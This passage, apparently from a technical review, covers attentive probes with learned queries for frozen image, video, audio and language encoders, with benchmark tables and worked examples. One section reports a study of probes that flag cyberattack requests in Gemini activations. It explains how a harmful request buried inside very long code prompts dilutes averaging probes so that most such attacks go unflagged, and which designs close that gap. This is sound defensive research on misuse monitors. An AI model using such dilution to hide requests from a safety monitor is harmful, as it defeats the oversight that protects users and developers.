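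Averages have another weakness that longer queries can't fix. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, point out that repeating all the evidence leaves a softmax average unchanged. In the four-token example, two copies of every token would again give 2.48, so the probe can't distinguish one suspicious passage from several identical ones. They change the normalisation so that the output grows slowly with repetition. At their usual setting, doubling the input raises the output by about 6.5%. In models that predict future links in networks, this change improved AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by only 0.41% on average.

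### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues ran the best test of dilution in probes. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and the team chose the alarm thresholds using only short prompts, so long prompts were new to the probes.

Each long attack was a harmful request surrounded by code from software repositories, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Long harmless prompts were built in a similar way from ordinary coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long attacks are close to the situation in the theorem, where a small amount of evidence appears in a varying position within a great deal of irrelevant text.

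The table gives results for the mean-pooled linear probe, the attentive probe and several variants. The weighted error covers all nine test sets, including short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks, and gives the most weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
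| Attentive | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attentive, with long training prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attentive in rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling windows in training, hard maximum in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attentive in training, hard maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
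| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |

The attentive probe missed 9.98% of short attacks, and the mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69%. Both failed almost completely on long attacks. Learning a query helped a little, but not nearly enough to make the probe usable.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attentive probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their stated reason for seeking a new design, which was that the probe suffers from "overtriggering", or too many false alarms, on long prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks, but error rates at a single threshold don't show how many.

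Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses to 1.34%, so the attentive design can handle long inputs. But the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out raised the cost of training by a factor of 22.

The 1.34% may not be comparable with the other figures. Every other miss rate on long attacks matches a whole number of misses out of 231 prompts, but this one doesn't. It matches 23 misses out of 1,718, and 1,718 is the size the team gives for the long-attack test set in its dataset statistics. The team also reports removing long attacks whose requests overlapped with the short training data, which left only 436 of 2,147. The long-trained probe was therefore probably tested on a larger set that included some familiar requests, which would lower its miss rate.

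### Rolling windows and hard maxima

The rolling-window probe avoids dilution by limiting how many tokens share the attention weight. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest one. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used the highest unweighted window average. In the 1,000-token example, with windows of four tokens for simplicity, any window that contains the informative token gives 2.48 and all the others give −1, so the output is 2.48 however much background text there is.

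The rolling-window probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, without any long training data. Its weighted error was lower than the ordinary attentive probe's, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. When the team repeatedly resampled its 100 training runs per design and picked the best by validation error, the rolling-window probe had the lower weighted error more than 99.6% of the time. Its exact miss rate is less certain because it depends on the threshold. When the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight in choosing thresholds, the miss rate rose to 9.96% for the rolling-window probe and 92.21% for the ordinary attentive probe.

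A hard maximum drops the softmax altogether. In Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax, each head takes the highest value score of any token, and the probe adds up the results. Background text can't lower a maximum, and these probes missed almost no long attacks. But it can raise one, so every harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

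The false alarm rates in the table vary widely with the training method. Training with attention and then switching to a hard maximum gave 43.97%, perhaps because training never pushed the value vector to give low scores to tokens that the query ignored. Training with rolling windows before making the same switch gave only 1.85%. Taking a maximum over windows during training penalizes any high-scoring stretch of harmless text, so the value vector learns to keep those scores down.

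Averaging over neighbouring tokens also protects against isolated spikes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defences against jailbreaks, averages a linear probe's scores over a sliding window during training. A passage therefore counts as harmful only if the scores stay high over consecutive tokens. The training loss gives extra weight to the positions where the probe is most confident that the text is harmful. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, which means only one number has to be stored.

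A linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average, without using a query, missed only 1.73% of long attacks. The combination of local averaging and a maximum therefore solved the problem of length. The rolling-window attentive probe had far fewer false alarms (1.23% against 13.55%), but it also had several heads, a small network under them and a different training procedure, so the queries may explain only part of the improvement.

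An automated search produced a similar design. The team gave an attentive probe as a starting point to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, the best probe took both the maximum and the minimum over tokens, so strong evidence against the label also counted. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The probe was trained only on shorter prompts, but the search used errors on some long ones as feedback, so long prompts did influence the design. In the resampling test, it almost exactly tied with the rolling-window probe.

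## Several queries: design, cost and results on image, video and audio encoders

The rolling-window probe in the Gemini study had several heads, each with its own query and values. Several heads are also standard in computer vision, where a probe may have to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. A probe with one query uses the same attention weights for every class, so a single weighting of the patches has to work for herons, teapots and fishing boats. With several queries, a probe can summarise the patches around a bird's beak separately from those around its legs and pass both summaries to the classifier.

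### The multi-head probe, step by step

Most vision probes copy multi-head attention from the transformer. For activations with d entries and a probe with M heads, the calculation has five steps.

1. The probe multiplies a learned input vector z by a d × d matrix, W_Q, and cuts the result into M queries, q_1 to q_M, with d/M entries each.
2. It multiplies each activation x_j by a second d × d matrix, W_K, and cuts the result in the same way. If K_h is the block of rows of W_K that belongs to head h, then K_h x_j is token j's key in that head.
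3. The dot product q_h · (K_h x_j) is token j's query score in head h. A softmax over the tokens turns these scores into the head's attention weights, a_hj.
4. A third matrix, W_V, with blocks V_1 to V_M, turns activations into values. Head h returns the weighted average of V_h x_j over all tokens.
5. The probe joins the M averages into one vector of d entries, and a linear classifier scores the classes.

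With d = 768 and 12 heads, each query has 64 entries.

The last two steps look different from the one-query probe, but they do the same job. The score for class c is the sum, over all heads and tokens, of

a_hj (v_hc · x_j)

plus a bias. Here v_hc is a value vector with d entries, which comes from multiplying the head's value matrix by the classifier's weights for class c. So for each class, the multi-head probe adds up M one-query probes. All the classes share the same M queries, but each class has its own value vector in every head.

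### Folding the key matrix into the query

Once training is over, z and W_Q are constants, so their product is constant too. The probe might as well learn the queries q_h directly and do without W_Q. The key matrix is also unnecessary, because

q_h · (K_h x_j) = (K_hᵀ q_h) · x_j = u_h · x_j

where K_hᵀ is K_h with its rows and columns swapped. The vector u_h = K_hᵀ q_h has d entries, like the activations, and is a query vector in the same sense as q in the one-query probe.

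With d = 4 and two heads, suppose K_1 has the rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and q_1 = (1, 3). The activation (1, 0, 2, 1) has the key (5, −1), so its score is 5 − 3 = 2. Combining K_1 and q_1 into one vector gives u_1 = K_1ᵀq_1 = (1, 3, 2, −3), whose dot product with the activation is also 1 + 0 + 4 − 3 = 2.

Psomas and colleagues, in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, therefore learn the vectors u_h directly, a design they call efficient probing (EP). EP can compute the same functions as the version with a key matrix, since some choice of K_h and q_h produces any given u_h. The two versions may still train differently, because a gradient step on two factors isn't the same as a step on their product. Learning u_h directly requires the query to be the same for every input, which rules out designs such as SimPool that compute a query from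 the input's average patch.

*LeAVJEPA* (2026), a model of video and sound, has a probe with "a single learnable query" and 12 heads. The algebra shows that this probe has 12 query vectors in activation space, one per head.

Deleting the key matrix without making the queries longer limits each query to part of the activation. The keys are then the activations, and the usual division into heads cuts each activation into M pieces, so head h can match its query only against piece h. In the example, the first head would use (1, 0) but not the other two entries. With 12 heads and 768 entries, each query would be matched against a block of 64 entries, and there is no reason to expect that block to contain the relevant information.

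Psomas and colleagues measured the effect of removing the key matrix on MAE ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer trained to reconstruct hidden image patches. With 12 heads, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%. With one head, which uses the whole activation rather than a piece of it, accuracy hardly changed (71.8% to 71.7%). EP with 12 queries reached 75.1%, the same as the 12-head probe with the key matrix.

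### Parameters and computation

The parameter counts in the table are for d = 768, 32 heads and 1,000 classes. The conventional probe in the table learns its queries directly. Computing them from z and W_Q would add 589,824 parameters.

| Part of the probe | With a key matrix | EP |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 590,592 | 24,576 |
| Values | 589,824 | 589,824 |
| Classifier | 769,000 | 769,000 |
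| Total | 1,949,416 | 1,383,400 |

(The formula in the EP paper gives 768,768 for the classifier, because it counts one bias per feature instead of one per class. The total that the paper reports for a one-query probe, 769,769, fits the larger number.)

The query and key part shrinks by a factor of 24, but the whole probe shrinks by only 29%. For the 196 patches of one image, computing EP's scores takes about 5 million multiplications, compared with 116 million with a key matrix. But running MAE ViT-B takes 17.58 billion operations, so EP saves less than 1% of the total computation unless the activations are already stored. Psomas and colleagues ran the full encoder throughout training.

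Making the values narrower gives a larger saving. W_V doesn't have to return d entries, and a shorter output also shrinks the classifier. With 48 queries and an output of 96 entries, each head contributes two numbers, and the probe has about 208,000 parameters. It reached 70.3% on MAE ViT-B. A linear probe on the [CLS] token reached 67.7% with almost four times as many parameters, so the advantage of attentive probing can't come only from having more parameters.

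### Which parts of the design matter

Many attentive probes differ only in which of these parts they keep. The table compares five such probes. AbMILP is the one-query pooling from multiple-instance learning, DELF comes from image retrieval, and the AIM and V-JEPA probes accompanied two families of pretrained encoders.

| Probe | Query vectors | Keys | Values | Between pooling and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
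| AbMILP | One | The activations | The activations | Nothing |
| DELF | One | Wx, with negative entries set to zero | Wx, with the same W | Nothing |
| AIM | Several | W_K x, after batch normalisation | W_V x, after batch normalisation | Nothing |
| V-JEPA | Several | W_K x, after layer normalisation | W_V x, after layer normalisation | A projection and a two-layer network |
| EP | Several | The activations | W_V x | Nothing |

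According to the EP paper's text and project page, DELF also replaces the softmax with softplus, which weights each token separately, although one table in the paper lists softmax.

On MAE ViT-B, AbMILP reached 71.7% on ImageNet and V-JEPA's design 74.1%, while AIM and EP both reached 75.1% with 12 heads. The layers that V-JEPA's design adds after pooling therefore didn't help here. Replacing AbMILP's dot-product scoring with a three-layer network raised its accuracy only to 72.8% and increased its parameter count to 1.95 million. Twelve plain queries were more accurate and used 1.36 million parameters.

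Accuracy levels off quickly as the number of queries grows. EP got 74.8% with 8 queries, 75.6% with both 32 and 64, and 75.5% with 128. More queries allow more separate weightings of the patches, but the gains may stop because each head gets a smaller share of the output, from 96 entries with 8 queries to 6 with 128.

The value matrix matters about as much as the keys did. Without it, each head averages whole activations but returns only its own piece of the average, and EP with 12 queries drops from 75.1% to 72.1%. Adding a value matrix also improved mean pooling, from 66.7% to 68.0%. A linear layer followed by a linear classifier can't represent anything that the classifier couldn't represent alone, so the extra 1.3 points must come from how the probe trained. When two probes differ by a point or so, then, the better one hasn't necessarily read more information.

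EP isn't the most accurate design on every dataset. On the scene dataset Places365, a full transformer block on top of MAE ViT-B reached 54.8%, against 53.7% for EP with 64 queries. The strongest argument for EP is that it comes close to the accuracy of much larger probes at a fraction of their size.

### Video: the V-JEPA probe

Attentive probing became common for video after *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) used it to evaluate V-JEPA. This encoder learns by predicting the activations of hidden regions of a video from the visible ones. It has no [CLS] token, and its training objective gives no particular reason to expect an average of its activations to be linearly separable. A 16-frame clip produces 1,568 tokens, which the probe has to reduce to one vector.

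Bardes and colleagues compared their attentive probe with average pooling followed by a linear classifier, using the same frozen encoder and one clip per video. The attentive probe raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400, where the label is an action, and from 50.1% to 66.2% on Something-Something v2, where the label depends on motion and can't easily be guessed from the objects in view. An appendix shows a gap of 24 points on Kinetics-400, but in that comparison the attentive probe also read eight clips instead of one.

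The 17-point gain can't be attributed to the queries alone, because V-JEPA's probe also has a two-layer network after pooling, which the baseline lacked. The results on MAE suggest that this network adds little for images, but nobody has shown the same for video.

Bardes and colleagues also tried the probe on two large image encoders, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. On iNaturalist 2021, which has thousands of species that often differ in small details, accuracy rose from 85.7% with a linear probe to 88.8% for DINOv2, and from 76.0% to 83.6% for OpenCLIP. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.5% to 86.2% for DINOv2 and from 86.2% to 85.3% for OpenCLIP. The linear results came from an earlier paper with its own training settings, so these small losses may not be real. The larger gains on iNaturalist are harder to attribute to different settings, and they would make sense if telling similar species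 apart depends on details in a few patches that are lost in a global summary.

### Images: gains by type of pretraining

Psomas and colleagues ran linear probes and EP on encoders pretrained in many ways. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for some of these encoders, with EP using 32 queries.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Linear | EP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Generating images by removing noise | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
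| SimMIM ViT-B | Reconstructing hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | Reconstructing hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 |
| CAPI ViT-L | Predicting features of hidden patches | 81.5% | 83.6% | 2.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
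| BYOL ResNet-50 | Matching two views of an image | 74.3% | 75.1% | 0.8 |
| DINO ViT-B | Matching two views of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Matching views and predicting hidden patches | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.4 |

Attentive probing helps most with encoders that aren't pretrained to summarize the whole image. MAE has a [CLS] token, but its training objective covers only the patches. DINO and DINOv2 train the [CLS] token to identify an image across different crops, so the token already contains the information a classifier needs.

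The fact that weak encoders have more room to improve doesn't explain the pattern. EP removed 36% of the linear probe's errors for DiT and 24% for MAE ViT-B, but only 3% for DINOv2. It removed 13% for SigLIP, which had a similar linear score to DINOv2.

EP closed more of the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning when labels were scarce, although a larger probe might be expected to need more labels. With 5% of ImageNet's training labels, about 64 images per class, MAE ViT-B reached 49.6% accuracy with a linear probe, 60.9% with EP and 64.7% with fine-tuning. EP closed three quarters of the gap with 5% of the labels and half of it with all of them.

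### Audio: when several sounds overlap

Sound is a harder test because a recording often has several correct labels. In *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) compared eleven ways of reading six frozen audio encoders, all transformers with about 86 million parameters that treat a spectrogram as an image. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination of encoder, dataset and probe, and averaged the results over five seeds.

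The table shows results on a small, balanced part of AudioSet, a collection of clips labelled with the sounds in them. The measure is mean average precision, which is how well the clips that contain a sound rank above those that don't, averaged over all classes of sound. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Encoder | Linear on [CLS] | Multi-head attention | EP | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE | 8.4 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 22.3 |
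| ASiT | 18.4 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Dasheng | 21.0 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| BEATs | 24.7 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 31.5 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 31.7 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 30.9 |

Both attentive probes beat the linear probe on five of the six encoders but did worse than it on BEATs. The BEATs patches do contain useful information, since the prototype probe in the last column scored 31.5 using the same patches.

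A prototype is a learned vector whose entries are all +1 or −1. The probe has ten prototypes per class, which makes thousands on AudioSet. For each prototype, it computes the cosine similarity with every patch and keeps only the highest value, then passes these maxima to a linear classifier. This is a form of max pooling, which also avoided dilution on long prompts. A short dog bark gets the same score from its prototype whether or not music plays through the rest of the clip. An attentive probe instead blends the patches it selects into one vector, which the loudest sounds may dominate.

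Results on clips with a single label support this explanation. On two datasets of spoken words and environmental sounds, multi-head attention beat the prototypes in six of ten comparisons. With Audio-MAE on spoken words, multi-head attention reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the prototypes and 12.4% for the linear probe. On AudioSet, the prototypes did better with every encoder. Some of that advantage may come from the large number of prototypes, which increases with the number of classes.

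Multi-head attention also beat EP by an average of about 2.5 points across the five general-audio datasets. The two designs can compute the same functions when they have equal numbers of heads, so the difference probably comes from the number of queries, other layers or the course of training.

Miron, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics*, tested seven encoders on recordings of birds, bats, frogs and other animals. Attention probes beat linear probes on all six transformers, with the largest gains mostly on those trained without labels. They didn't beat linear probes on the seventh encoder, EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

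Miron and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet doesn't model how sounds unfold over time, so there is less for attention to use. Overfitting is another possibility, because EfficientNet's activations are so wide that the attention probe on its last layer had 105 million parameters, 20 times as many as EfficientNet itself. The attention probes on the transformers had 2.4 million parameters, 64 times as many as the transformers' linear probes.

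The same study tested probes that combine the encoder's layers, using one learned weight per layer, normalised with a softmax. Using all the layers worked better than using only the last one for every encoder and both kinds of probe. The weights are learned for each dataset and don't change with the recording. For bird species, they were larger on the upper layers of encoders trained with labels and on the middle layers of encoders trained without them. For identifying individual bats, the lower layers got more weight.

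### A rival design: reading patches in a learned order

Attention pooling ignores the order of the patches. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose a probe that uses a learned order. It scores each patch with a learned vector, similar to a query, and sorts the patches by score. The sorting is approximate so that gradients can pass through it. A recurrent layer then processes the patches in that order, and a linear classifier takes its final output as input.

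The recurrent layer gives each position in the order a fixed coefficient, so a patch's influence depends on its rank. Under a softmax, it depends on how far the patch's score is above the others. One can calculate exactly how reordering the patches would change the probe's output.

With MAE ViT-B on ImageNet, the ordered probe reached 70.3% after five epochs, against 67.7% for attention pooling and 58.1% for mean pooling. Reading the patches in random order gave 64.0%, so the learned order accounts for about six points. A larger transformer probe with three million parameters reached 71.6%.

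The advantage didn't carry over to every encoder. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the ordered probe reached 82.3% accuracy with DINOv2, while a linear probe on [CLS] reached 89.5%. With MAE on CUB, the ordered probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across seeds.

Wang and Zhang didn't test EP, and their ImageNet figures aren't comparable with those of Psomas and colleagues, who trained for 90 epochs. EP on MAE ViT-B reached 60.0% after 10 epochs and 75.6% by the end of training. The ordered probe beat the attention pooling in Wang and Zhang's experiment, but it's unclear whether it would beat a probe with 32 queries after full training.

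### Probing compared with light fine-tuning

If a probe may have a million parameters, using them to adapt the encoder instead might work better. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by adding a small trainable correction to each of the original weight matrices, which stay fixed. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters. Unlike a probe, LoRA changes the encoder's activations.

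Psomas and colleagues tried more than 40 LoRA configurations on MAE ViT-B.

| Method | Trainable parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on [CLS] | 0.77 million | 67.7% |
| EP, half-width output | 0.75 million | 74.9% |
| EP, full width | 1.38 million | 75.6% |
| Best LoRA, all layers | 1.95 million | 76.7% |
| LoRA and EP together | 0.85 million | 77.0% |

LoRA on a single layer needed about 1.2 million parameters to approach the accuracy EP reached with 0.75 million. LoRA on all layers was more accurate than EP but used more parameters. Combining LoRA and EP was more accurate than the best version of either alone and used fewer parameters, which suggests that changing the activations, as LoRA does, and selecting among them, as EP does, solve different problems.

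LoRA also specialises the encoder more. To test this, the researchers trained each method on one dataset, then classified images from another by finding the most similar training images. EP's features did better than LoRA's in five of six such transfers. After training on photographs of cars, for instance, EP's features scored 51.7% on ImageNet and LoRA's scored 45.8%, slightly below the untouched encoder's 46.1%. LoRA did better all three times on the dataset used for training, so a probe makes most sense when one encoder has to serve many tasks.

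### Do attentive probes rank encoders more fairly?

Psomas and colleagues argue that linear probing underrates encoders such as MAE, whose information is spread over patches rather than gathered in [CLS]. Rauch and colleagues make the same argument about audio, and Miron and colleagues warn that benchmarks that use a linear probe on the last layer may misjudge encoders.

The opposing view is that an attentive probe measures what a stronger probe can extract from a representation, which is different from how useful the representation is as it stands. Someone who searches a photo collection by similarity, without labels, uses the encoder's vectors unchanged. When ImageNet images are classified by their nearest neighbours, MAE ViT-B reaches 46.1% and DINO ViT-B reaches 76.1%. That 30-point gap matters to this user, even though it shrinks to 2.2 points with EP.

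Stronger probes also tend to narrow the score differences between encoders, and between layers of the same encoder. On MAE ViT-B, a linear probe scores 45.8% at layer 6 and 67.7% at layer 12, while EP scores 69.6% and 75.6%. EP scores slightly higher at layer 10 than at layer 12, so the best layer also depends on the probe.

Psomas and colleagues highlight changes in ranking between linear probing and EP, but the new leads are small. MAE ViT-B trails BYOL by 6.6 points with a linear probe and leads by 0.5 with EP. CAPI trails CLIP by 0.8 with a linear probe and leads by 0.2 with EP. Both leads are smaller than the 1.3 points that a redundant value matrix added to mean pooling. The comparison between MAE and BYOL also doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining method, because the BYOL encoder is a ResNet-50 with less than a third of MAE's parameters.

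The study's five ViT-B encoders pretrained on ImageNet allow a cleaner test. Their order from best to worst is the same with a linear probe and with EP: BEiTv2, iBOT, DINO, MAE and SimMIM. Full fine-tuning, however, puts SimMIM and MAE above DINO. If fine-tuning is the standard, EP measures the performance gaps between these encoders more accurately than a linear probe does, but it doesn't correct their order.

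Audio encoders change rank more often, and the changes do not support treating attention pooling as a neutral way to compare encoders. Averaged over the five general-audio datasets of Rauch and colleagues, BEATs ranks first with a linear probe, fourth with EP and first again with prototypes. ASiT falls from second with the linear probe to last with both EP and prototypes. ASiT's fall looks trustworthy because two quite different probes produce it. BEATs falls only with EP, so its fall looks like a quirk of attention pooling.

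The choice of probe can also make a new encoder's lead look clearer. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) reports that its audio-visual encoder is the best in all six comparisons with an attentive probe and in four of six with a linear one.

The EP leaderboard removes some of this freedom by using the same training schedule and 32 queries for each of its 37 encoders. It publishes nearest-neighbour, linear and EP results side by side. For the linear probe, contributors must choose between [CLS] and the mean based on the encoder's architecture, not on which scores higher.

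Some differences remain. EP uses both [CLS] and the patches for encoders such as DINO, but only the patches for others. SigLIP's linear score uses a plain mean instead of the encoder's pretrained attention pooling, so part of SigLIP's gain from EP may only make up for leaving that pooling out. The leaderboard also reports the best epoch on the validation images, which slightly inflates the scores of probes that peak early and then get worse. According to *Efficient Probing heads*, the download page for the trained probes, 12 of the encoders had early peaks.

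The gap between the linear and EP scores is often the most useful number on such a leaderboard. When the gap is large, the encoder's patches hold information that its summary lacks, and a small set of learned queries is worth training. For DINOv2, the gap is only 0.4 points, so a linear probe on [CLS] is usually enough for ImageNet-like tasks.

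## Queries computed from the input or from a description

Once training ends, the queries described so far are constants. A query that picks out beaks is applied unchanged to photographs of teapots. The alternative is to compute the query,

q = g(c)

where g is a query generator, a trained network, and c is the information it receives. If c is the input's own activations, the query can change from one image to the next. If c is a description in words, one generator can supply queries for many concepts, perhaps including some with no labelled examples. Queries can also depend on one another, which helps keep two of them from reading the same patches. The drawback is that a generator with access to the input or the description may solve part of the task without the frozen network.

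### A query from the mean activation

Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep It SimPool*, compute the query from the average activation x̄:

q = W_Q x̄

score of token j = q · (W_K x_j) / √d

A softmax turns the scores into weights, as usual. SimPool also normalises the activations and replaces the weighted average with a function between the average and the maximum.

Since x̄ is an average over all tokens, token j's score is the average of its pairwise scores with every token. SimPool can therefore compare a token with the rest of the input, which a free query cannot do. It needs only N dot products, while self-attention needs N².

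Suppose the evidence is always in the token that differs from the rest. The first input has three activations (1, 0) and one (0, 1), and the second has three (0, 1) and one (1, 0). A free query that gives more weight to the odd token in the first input gives more weight to the common tokens in the second. Instead, let q = −4x̄, where x̄ is the mean activation, and use the activations as keys, without the √d scaling. In the first input, x̄ is (0.75, 0.25), so the common tokens each score −3 and the odd one scores −1. The odd token gets 71% of the weight, and by symmetry it gets the same share in the second input.

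This ability seems to matter little for photographs. In a test with a small ResNet trained on a fifth of ImageNet, SimPool reached 57.1% accuracy. Forcing W_Q and W_K to be equal, which rules out the odd-one-out solution, reduced this to 56.4%. Starting from a learned constant instead of the mean gave 56.3%, so adapting the query to the image added 0.8 points. Psomas and colleagues trained the encoder together with the pooling, so these figures don't measure the gain for a frozen encoder. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tested SimPool on frozen encoders and found moderate accuracy for its size. With d = 768, W_Q and W_K together have 1.18 million parameters, 48 times as many as 32 free queries.

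Dilution affects the query itself when a few tokens, such as a one-line question in a long document, determine what the probe should look for. As in mean pooling, averaging shrinks such a cue more than it shrinks the noise, so the mean of a long input, and therefore the query, mostly reflects the input's general subject and style. The query is then nearly constant across inputs of the same kind, and SimPool behaves much like a probe with a free query, still able to select tokens but unable to adapt to the cue.

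A changing query also makes monitoring require more computation. Each new token changes x̄, and therefore the scores of all earlier tokens, so the two running sums that suffice for a free query are not enough.

Another option is to compute the query from the summary token, as W_Q x_CLS. This token may preserve a rare cue that is lost in the mean, but only if pretraining made the token informative, which MAE's pretraining does not. Vision transformers use the same mechanism internally. The [CLS] token starts as a learned constant, and each later layer computes a new query from the token's updated value. In a small vision transformer trained with labels for 100 epochs, [CLS] reached 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet and SimPool reached 74.3%. The [CLS] version needed five extra blocks to exceed SimPool's accuracy.

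### A query from a caption

Vision-language models have one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching pairs similar vectors. SigLIP pools the image patches with a learned free query, so an image has the same vector whatever caption it is compared with. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, use the caption's text vector t instead:

q = W_Q t

FLAIR computes the query from the caption, so a caption about a truck pools different image patches than a caption about the worker beside it. FLAIR also adds an empty token, a vector of zeros, so that when a caption is unrelated to the image, attention weight can go to that token instead of the patches.

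With three million training images, a model that used a single vector per image ranked the correct image first for 28.3% of COCO captions. Replacing that vector with caption-dependent pooling raised this to 32.0%, but the model then has to pool every image again for every caption. COCO's test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, which makes 125 million image-caption pairs.

FLAIR is not a probe, because it trains both encoders along with the pooling. The same change raised the score on one dataset for segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image, from 3.1 to 36.9. This test compares patches with text directly, without the pooling layer, so the gain came from changes in the patches themselves. A probe based on this design would freeze both encoders and train only the pooling. Related models vary the pooling further. *β-CLIP* (2025) splits the text into pieces of different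 lengths and uses each as a query, and *FaNe* (2025) makes the attention sparse.

### Locating a concept from its description

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a frozen language model, Llama3-8B. The generator is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the parameters of another computation. It receives a phrase such as "the country of a city" and finds where the model represents that concept. An interchange intervention tests the result by copying part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If the right part of the activation for "Paris" replaces the corresponding part for "Vienna", the model should complete "Vienna is in" with "France".

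HyperDAS does this in four steps.

1. A transformer with eight blocks reads the description, along with Llama's activations on both prompts. Its last output vector, e, serves as the query.
2. It compares e with every pair of tokens, one from each prompt, and a softmax converts the scores to weights. An additional option leaves a token unchanged. In the example, the chosen pair is "nna", the end of "Vienna", and "Paris".
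3. A small network turns e into a vector v, which reorients a learned set of 128 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. If the rows of R′ are the original directions, the new ones are R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv). The reflection keeps them at right angles to each other.
4. HyperDAS copies only the part of the activation that lies along those directions, adding RᵀR(x_Paris − x_nna) to x_nna.

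The score on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating such attributes, averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate generator for each of five entity types, and 80.7% with one generator for all of them. The previous best method, which always edits the last token of the name, scored 76.0%. Most of the gain came from verbs (19 points) and cities (15.5 points), while the gain for Nobel laureates was half a point.

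It isn't clear that HyperDAS does better because it finds the concept's location. On city names with three tokens, it read from the last token at least 95% of the time but wrote to the second-to-last. If the concept had a single location, both should use it. When Sun and colleagues trained a version to treat the two prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9%, barely above the older method. Most of the loss was on verbs, but the result for cities stayed high.

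### Queries that interact

The architecture allows two free queries to read the same patches. Slot attention makes its queries, called slots, compete by using a softmax over the slots to divide each patch among them. Each slot then rescales its shares to sum to one, uses them as weights to average the patches, and updates itself with the result before the next round.

Suppose a beak patch scores 2 and 1.5 for two queries, and a leg patch scores 0 and 1. Two independent queries would give the beak 88% and 62% of their weight, so both would mostly read the beak. If the slots compete for patches, the first gives the beak 70% of its weight, but the second gives it only 34% and mostly reads the leg.

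As a pooling layer for ImageNet, slot attention improved a small vision transformer trained for 100 epochs only slightly, reaching 72.9% against 72.7% for [CLS]. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* shows that slot attention reduces to efficient probing, the free multi-query design, when it runs for a single round with learned starting vectors and no update network, so the queries don't interact.

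The Perceiver Resampler in the vision-language model Flamingo and the Q-Former in BLIP-2 also start from a set of learned queries. In the Resampler, each query attends to the image features and the other queries in the same step. In the Q-Former, the queries alternate between attending to each other and attending to the image features. Both components read a frozen image encoder, but they output a fixed number of vectors for a language model, so they are adapters between two networks. *DecQ* (2026) describes a similar component that collects fine detail from a frozen encoder and passes it to an image decoder.

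Queries that interact with one another can also form a probe. *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated images that adds learned queries to the input of a frozen vision transformer. At every block, the queries attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image tokens can't attend to the queries, so the image's activations don't change. Training adjusts only the queries' starting vectors and a linear classifier. After the first block, the queries depend on the image, and the frozen network computes them. The probe therefore tests what the network's existing weights can extract when given a new kind of token, which may be more than the network extracts in normal use.

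| Design | Query depends on | Network it reads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPool | Mean activation | Usually trained with it | Pooling layer, or a probe if the encoder is frozen |
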